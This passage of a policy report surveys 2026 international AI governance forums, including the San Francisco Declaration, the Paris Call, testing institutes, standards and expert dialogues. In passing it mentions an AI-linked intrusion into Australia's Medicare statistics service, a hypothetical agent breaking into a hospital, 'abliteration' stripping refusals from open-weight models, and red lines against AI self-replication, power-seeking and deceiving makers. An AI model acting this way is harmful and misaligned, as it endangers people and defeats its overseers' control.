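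Ten of the members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. According to the summary in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agreed to identify and protect sensitive technology, including software, components and knowledge whose theft could give a hostile country a military advantage. They agreed to do the same for infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They also agreed to reduce their dependence on concentrated suppliers, and proposed five working groups on subjects ranging from AI adoption to "SI security and resilience".

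The declaration is mainly about who controls the materials and machines, and almost none of it concerns AI safety. It doesn't require governments to test any models. Still, many suppliers of those materials and machines would matter to any agreement that tracked chips. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed, despite their importance to chipmaking. The meeting was a retreat for the group's founders, so the two governments' absence doesn't prove that they refused.

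The signatories did not name China, but they referred to economic coercion and non-market practices, phrases American officials often use about it. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied the next day that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive "small circles" (Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet). Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) more harshly accused the ten signatories of politicising and blockading the supply chain. Both sides have a case. China has restricted exports of rare earths, which many high-tech products need, so its customers have good reason to look for other suppliers. But a group that sets out to deny technology to rivals is exclusive by design, and China cannot earn membership by behaving better.

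The quarrel did not stop diplomacy between the two countries. When a journalist asked Mao whether the declaration would affect the coming meeting between Trump and Xi, Mao said only that the two sides were in contact about it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later.

It is too early to say what Pax Silica has changed, and the money is hard to trace. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full sum is tiny compared with what the largest American companies are spending on AI this year, although the department also hopes to attract private and sovereign investors. For a separate project that would use AI to check cargo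 in Panama, the department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing gave the estimated total funding as $0.

### The Paris Call

Macron's own initiative focuses much more on safety. The Élysée published its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and Britain. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Two weeks later, Macron put the totals at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Of the original Paris signatories, only Britain and Japan also signed the San Francisco Declaration.

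The signatories made three main commitments. They will work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish their non-sensitive test findings in a standard format. They accept that companies and governments are accountable according to their roles, and governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for cross-border damage. They will also share information about serious incidents and try to classify them the same way.

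Developers have made some specific promises, including to build mechanisms that can shut down a model, even during training and internal use. If a company such as OpenAI had had a reliable mechanism of this kind in June, it might have limited the intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics service, provided somebody had noticed in time. But the promise covers only operations the developer controls, so it does not apply to copies of an open-weight model. The developers acknowledge that such copies are at risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but do not say what they will do about it.

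The French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk and asks for outside testing only "where appropriate". The criticism is fair, especially since leaders of more than 20 countries had called for binding measures only seven weeks earlier (The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026)). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, and the two governments had also stayed out of the earlier call for binding measures (The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026)).

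The Paris Call shows that companies can commit to international principles even when their government is reluctant to. Two of the leading American developers have accepted its principles, though Washington has not. No Chinese company did the same, and signing a foreign text that Beijing had not endorsed would be riskier for a Chinese company. Governments that recruit companies directly may therefore end up with part of the American industry and none of the Chinese one.

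### Testing institutes and standards

The Paris signatories want to use an existing network of government testers to make their evaluations comparable. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States have also dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

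The network has no power over companies or its members, but it has held joint exercises in which institutes in different countries ran the same tests on the same model and compared the results. They found that small differences in method could change a model's score, so two governments can't enforce a common threshold until they measure in the same way. China and the United States could agree on a red line for biological risk, test the same model in good faith and still disagree about whether it crosses that line.

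China's closest counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese researchers presented in Paris in February 2025. It links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, and was set up largely to represent them abroad. The right partner in China is hard to find because the association can speak to foreigners, but its members do the testing and the ministries make the rules. A foreign institute that wanted to run a joint test would probably need all three.

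The United States and China already work together every year on technical standards for AI, through a joint committee of two standards organisations, ISO and IEC. The committee has written these standards since 2017, and each participating country's standards body has one vote. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets out how an organisation should manage the risks of the AI it makes or uses. Companies in both countries have obtained certificates of compliance. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing risk, but it is little evidence of whether a particular model is safe.

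These standards are voluntary, but they can gain legal force. A government can write one into its own law, and World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate purpose. An agreed method for testing models could therefore spread to many countries without a new treaty. But an international standard often takes about three years to write, and three years ago the best AI models could not do most of what now worries governments.

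### Military AI

Military forums have lost support. The main one outside the UN is a series of conferences on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call to action. At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text. The United States and China did not sign, even though the text, like the earlier ones, was a non-binding statement of principles.

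Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade under a convention on inhumane weapons. The United States and China both take part, but the members decide by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. A majority in the General Assembly has repeatedly voted for more action. However, a treaty that excluded the countries developing these weapons would mainly bind those least likely to use them.

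If Bessent described it correctly, the understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions goes further than what either was willing to sign with a larger group nine months earlier. A private understanding is easier for two leaders to accept than a text that dozens of other governments can hold them to.

### Meetings of experts

Scientists can discuss loss of control more freely than officials can. The best-known Track 2 meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior researchers from China and the West, including Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. The first meeting was near Oxford in October 2023, and later ones were in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

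In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list of red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power in ways its makers did not intend, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities. The list is more detailed than anything the Chinese and US governments have agreed on, and it suggests that specialists can understand each other even though the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

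It is much harder to show that the meetings influenced policy. Chinese officials mentioned loss of control more often in the years after the meetings started, but ChatGPT, DeepSeek and several accidents could also explain the change. The researchers who attend are unusually worried about extreme risks, so their agreement is not evidence that the two countries' AI industries or armies would agree. But the meetings have certainly produced a group of people in both countries who know each other and could advise officials at short notice.

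### Do so many forums help?

The table lists the main forums and what they have recently produced.

| Forum | US in | China in | Countries | Binding | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Voted against it, but two American members | Two Chinese members | 40 individual experts | No | Briefs on AI agents and capacity-building, 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Has a seat | Has a seat | 193 | No | First session, July 2026 |
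| UN Security Council | Yes, with a veto | Yes, with a veto | 15 | It can be | Meeting on frontier AI, September 2026 |
| Summits after Bletchley | Signed in New Delhi | Signed in New Delhi | 88 signatories, including organisations | No | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
| WAICO | No | Yes | 38 founding members | Only the founding agreement | Chinese ratification, November 2026 |
| Pax Silica | Yes | No | 24, plus the EU and Taiwan | No | San Francisco Declaration by ten members, November 2026 |
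| Paris Call | No | No | 18 | No | Text of November 2026 |
| Network of testing institutes | Yes | Not a founder | 9 founders, plus the EU | No | Joint tests |
| ISO/IEC committee | Yes | Yes | Several dozen | Only if a law adopts a standard | ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 |
| REAIM | Did not sign in 2026 | Did not sign in 2026 | 35 signatories in 2026 | No | A Coruña text, February 2026 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Experts only | Experts only | None | No | Statements on red lines and human control |

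One worry about having so many forums is that governments will choose the ones that require the least of them. The table gives this some support. Both powers signed in New Delhi, where the commitments were voluntary and broad, but neither signed the more specific Paris Call. Each also leads a group in which the other does not question it.

But this explanation doesn't fit every case. In 2025 the United States refused to sign a statement that required very little of it, and in 2026 it signed a declaration that required about as much. The difference may have been the wording, the host or what Washington wanted from India that month. China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, although neither text imposed binding duties. Governments seem to care about who is hosting, who else has signed and how the wording will be received at home, as well as what a text requires. A single forum wouldn't remove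 those concerns, and if one power stayed away, there would be no other forum to turn to.

Having several forums has already helped China and the United States stay in contact. Official talks between Washington and Beijing stopped for more than two years after Geneva, but during that time Chinese and American experts kept meeting, the standards committee kept working, and both governments sent people to the summits. A government that dislikes one forum can also use another without losing face.

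Membership rules are a more serious problem than the number of forums. Kazakhstan was a founder of WAICO, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists it as a member of Pax Silica. Joining both makes sense for a country that wants Chinese training and American chips. If the State Department acts on its draft letter against "duplicative initiatives", Kazakhstan may have to leave one of the two groups. The groups would then start to resemble blocs, and countries would choose between them for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. China could make the same mistake by discouraging WAICO's members from working with American-led groups.

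Duplication also wastes the time of officials in small foreign ministries. A ministry with two officials for all of technology policy can't prepare for the Dialogue, a summit, WAICO and a standards committee in the same year. Rich countries can, so having many forums gives them more influence than their seats alone would.

Overlap between forums matters most when a job needs one answer, such as deciding what counts as an AI incident. The United States and China need a definition for their channel, the Paris signatories want to align their own classifications, and European law has its own reporting duties. Bengio asked the Security Council in September for a common definition, and in Bridgetown Guterres called for more openness about incidents and near misses. Four separate definitions would leave six pairs to reconcile, and a company whose agent broke into a foreign hospital might have to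 report it under one definition but not another. It would be better for one small group of testers, including Chinese experts, to write a definition and for the other forums to adopt it.

The Center on International Cooperation suggests that work by coalitions, the American and Chinese governments, and the UN might eventually come together in UN processes open to all countries. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident would be a good first attempt at this, because it would restrict nobody's models and reveal few secrets. The network of institutes could draft a definition in time for the 2027 Geneva summit, but it would first have to invite China.
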